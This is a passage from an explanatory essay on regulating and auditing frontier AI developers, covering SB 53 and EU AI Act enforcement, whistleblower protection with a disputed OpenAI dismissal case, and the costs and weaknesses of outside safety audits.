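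California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models before releasing them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an outside audit.

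| | White House accord | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Who checks** | An auditor the company hires | The European Commission | The state's attorney general |
| **Power to inspect models** | None for the government | Yes | No specific power |
| **Largest fine** | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.005% of its turnover. The effect also depends on the chance of being caught. If that is 10%, as it was for each guilty site when inspectors visited 10 out of 100, the expected fine is $60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would then be worth adopting to avoid the EU fine, but not the Californian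 one.

This understates the effect of both laws, because a company that breaks them may also lose customers or face lawsuits. It may overstate the European law's effect, since regulators rarely impose the maximum fine and companies can spend years appealing. A fine also does little to deter a company that expects to win a race worth trillions, and it can't be collected after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to enforce it. Powers to stop a release before it causes harm are more useful against such risks.

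The effect of both laws also depends on what they require of companies, and even large fines can be insufficient if a law does not apply to the dangerous work. SB 53 can make a company's voluntary promise enforceable in court, which Anthropic's promise to pause never was. But the company writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers can dispute how far the Commission's powers extend to models that a company uses only internally.

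### Protecting staff who report gaps

Pasechnik exposed the Soviet weapons programme, not inspectors. Staff can tell outsiders about a secret site or an undisclosed model, which inspectors would miss if they sampled only declared ones. Suppose five employees know about a serious gap and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 67%. If fear of dismissal reduces each employee's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 23%.

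SB 53 forbids large developers to punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act. Neither set of rules gives staff a general right to discuss confidential matters with an outside evaluator, who may be best able to understand what they have found.

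In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, lead author of the safety case for preventing leaks by AI agents. The company says a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and uncovered a breach of trust beyond what they have described. It says it did not dismiss them for raising concerns and has never dismissed anyone for that. It also says it is completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

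The three dispute this and believe OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to board members and safety leaders, they denied leaking a story to the press about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said Korbak had communicated with outside experts about a security incident while the company was still working out its policies, and had tried to follow the rules at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and said that managers knew about this and that sensitive details had been removed from what was shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment, had asked for that access to end, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes.

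Outsiders have not seen the investigation and cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, because otherwise it will trust fewer employees with the information that safety work requires. But the three also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen under either account, because employees who do not know what they are allowed to say will tend to say much less than they could.

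Clear disclosure rules would help both the company and its staff. The company could agree in writing with each auditor on what employees may disclose without a manager's permission, and name someone outside management to settle doubtful cases quickly. Staff would then know what they could safely disclose, and the company could cite the rule if it dismissed someone for a real breach.

### What inspections cost

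Any serious inspection exposes some secrets. Drug companies feared this in 2001, and AI companies need to protect their models' weights. An inspector's notes could also help someone get around a company's defences. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from company takeovers and other fields, such as letting a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under strict agreements. Different auditors can examine different parts of the company so that none of them knows everything, but someone then has to make sure they don't miss dangers that no single auditor's part covers.

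Outside scrutiny can also make people inside a company less frank. NTIA, a US government agency, has noted that organisations may go easy on themselves when they assess their own work, but that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage them from examining it rigorously. A manager who expects a regulator to read every internal report may prefer not to commission one. Regulators can reduce this danger by punishing a company less for a fault it finds and fixes itself than for one it conceals.

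Auditors may also come to see things as their clients do, even when nobody bribes or threatens them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. Many of them know the staff they are assessing or may want to work with them later. Waiting periods between jobs would help, but overly long ones may leave nobody to do the audits. The six signatories gave themselves four weeks from their December meeting to find auditors.

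The shortage makes box-ticking more likely. Evaluators often get a few days with a model and rarely more than a few weeks, while certifying an aircraft takes months. A company may also update a model soon after the audit, leaving a report on a version its customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, and want automated monitoring between full reviews. Outside testers with deep access have already found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own AI agents.

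Checking an auditor's work is harder than checking whether a company has hired an auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's licence. It could repeat a random selection of audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did. It could also ask a company to plant a known fault in a test system without telling the auditor. If an auditor has only a 40% chance of noticing such a fault, there is a 99% chance that it will miss at least one in five trials.
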